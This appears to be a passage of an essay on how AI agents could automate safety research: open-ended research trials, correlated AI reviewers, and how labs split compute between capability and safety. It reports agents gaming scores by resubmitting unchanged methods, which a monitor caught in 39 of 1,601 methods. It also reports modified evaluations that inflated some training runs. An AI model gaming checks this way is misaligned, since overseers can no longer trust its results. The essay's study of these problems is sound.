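Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. No automatic test could mark the agents' attempts, so the papers' own authors graded them. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from what a model expects. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run AI models, and separate credit for experiments.

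The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They began with ideas the authors found reasonable, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. Neither changed direction fundamentally after the first ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. Both had more than half of their $3,000 left at the end.

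The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Another attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and may have favoured approaches they had used themselves. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. These are good reasons not to generalise much, but the papers' flaws were serious enough that bias probably doesn't explain the rejections.

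The main experiments in both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the tasks probably explain more of the difference in results than the model does. Chen's agents got a useful score after every attempt, while Kirgis's had to judge for themselves whether an idea was worth pursuing.

#### Newer models

The rejected papers may already understate what agents can do. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a September review, points out that almost all tests of research agents used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On one benchmark of scientific work, Opus 4.8 scored 10% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, while Fable 5.1 scored 53% and Astra 65%. However, the models' developers reported the two higher scores, and a benchmark gives agents a clear target, which the two open-ended questions did not.

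AI systems have become more capable, but their work still can't be fully trusted. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes six early runs in which Claude Fable 5 tried to train a small model. Its best run on a coding test scored 54%, versus 32% for the older Opus 4.6. But in another run it spent about 72% of its time investigating slow training, and contaminated data or changes to the official evaluation inflated the scores of some runs.

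### Research that is hard to check

Much safety research is more like the two open-ended questions than the ten failures with tests. For example, a company may have to decide whether good behaviour in thousands of tests means that a more capable AI will behave well once it has real power, and nobody can safely find out by giving it that power.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems doing research could get such judgements badly wrong even without trying to sabotage the work. If developers train AI to produce research that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. AI mistakes may also differ from human ones, which makes them harder for reviewers to spot. Many copies of one model may share the same blind spot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

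If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of *c*, averaging the judgements of *n* reviewers is only as accurate as averaging those of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent ones. With *c* at 0.1 (an invented figure), the average from a thousand copies of an AI reviewer is about as accurate as the average from ten independent reviewers, and so is the average from a million copies. More computing power would produce more reviews without making the conclusion much more reliable.

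Some errors are easier to catch. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods in Chen's experiment. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 was among the methods the team reported, which is reassuring about those results, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They also point out that agents can't work this way on a failure that nobody can yet measure.

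A million researcher-years of AI labour could therefore make human work on measurable problems nearly redundant while adding little to work on problems where progress is hard to check. For those problems, the ratio of late to early effort might stay close to 28.

### What this means for present work

One conclusion is that AI labour will far outweigh present research. Someone may spend two years looking for a training method that reduces flattery, only for AI agents to find a better one in a weekend. If that happens before transformative AI arrives, whether early or late, the two years of work will have added almost nothing.

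The other conclusion is that present work matters most where it makes future AI systems more useful as researchers. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the field into experiments, conceptual research on what alignment means and how to measure it, and directly making particular systems more aligned. Automating experiments requires much the same abilities as automating AI development, so he sees little need for the safety community to speed it up. He thinks the prospect of experiments becoming easy to run makes it more important to decide what they should measure. He also favours helping AI do conceptual research, though progress is hard to verify and the work could contribute to dangerous technology.

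Chen's experiment gives this view some support. The methods from agents working on flattery closed 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score when the agents had a literature review, and 21% when they didn't. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may partly be chance. But the agents also relied on earlier human work in other ways. Nearly all the methods for flattery built on an idea people had published in 2023, and people had written the tests that set the agents' goal.

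However, agents that started from one of the 30 human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction. On problems that already have good tests, a person may now contribute more by improving the tests than by suggesting what to try.

Preparatory work, like recruitment in Cotton-Barratt's second model, also has almost the same leverage whenever AI arrives. Suppose better tests make all safety work done by AI 1% more productive, and each doubling of total effort adds five percentage points to the chance of success. In the early world, the tests add about 0.07 of a point if AI does 1,000,000 researcher-years of work, and 0.06 if it does only 50,000. In the late world, they also add about 0.06.

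The comparison assumes that nobody else would have produced equally good tests. That is less likely if AI comes late, because many more people will have another 15 years to try. Tests designed around today's models may also be useless by then. This restores the preference for early scenarios, though for a different reason than their small total of researcher-years.

Preparation is also more urgent if takeoff is fast. A company that needs three months to set up its tests and decide which AI researchers to trust loses an eighth of a two-year takeoff but all of a three-month one. In the three-month case, it gets useful AI labour only if people have done some of that work beforehand.

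### Who will pay for the computing power

The companies that develop AI will have the most AI workers, but they can also use them to make AI more capable. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing power between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Ghaffary gives a range of 6 to 12% for safety monitoring, but EconoTimes attributes the 12% to research led by AI, so 6% seems the better figure for safety. The 6% estimate is self-reported and covers one week at one company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect such figures to change if developers agreed to slow down.

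The effect of giving safety research more computing power depends on where that power comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the extra power for safety comes from customers' share, AI capabilities advance on the same schedule. If it comes from capability research, progress slows, which leaves more time to learn how to make each new level of AI safe but also delays the benefits to customers.

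In Gan's main example, taking computing power from customers early in takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Cutting capability research as well lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on an assumed link between safety research and risk that nobody has measured, so they are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting a policy's effects.

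Companies could lower the ratio of late to early effort by giving safety a larger share of their research computing power. Suppose the 50,000 researcher-years of AI labour in the fast early takeoff come from using 6% of that computing power for safety and the other 94% for capability progress. If companies raised safety's share to 25%, safety would get about 4.2 times as much AI labour per month. If progress slowed in proportion to the cut in capability's share, takeoff would also last a quarter longer. The early world would then get about 260,000 researcher-years instead of 50,000, and the ratio would fall from 21 to below 5.

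Companies may not move computing power to safety voluntarily, since doing so could put them behind their rivals. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log their use of computing power so that outsiders can check whether they have kept to an agreement. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of the total to 20%, while customers get 51%. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) asks for a much weaker promise. Companies would give safety a quarter of their computing power once AI scored 205 on Epoch's capabilities index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd puts AI that surpasses top experts at about 210, so in a fast takeoff the promise might take effect only shortly before the danger it is meant to address.

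Philanthropists could pay instead. The Counterfactual, a blog that has proposed ways to spend the OpenAI Foundation's money, suggests funding computing clusters reserved for safety work. At $22 an hour, the cost in Anthropic's spring experiment, 50,000 researcher-years would cost $2.2 billion and 1,000,000 would cost $44 billion. The smaller sum is about twice what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The price could fall as AI becomes more efficient, or rise if companies bid against each other for chips during takeoff.

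Money doesn't guarantee access to the best models either. Kirgis's team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Developers may have good reasons for such limits, but even a donor with billions of dollars might then have access only to weaker models than the companies use themselves.

This makes influence inside the companies unusually valuable if takeoff is fast. In the example with 50,000 researcher-years of AI labour, raising safety's share of research computing power from 6% to 7% would add more than 8,000 researcher-years, nearly as much as all the human safety work done in the early world.
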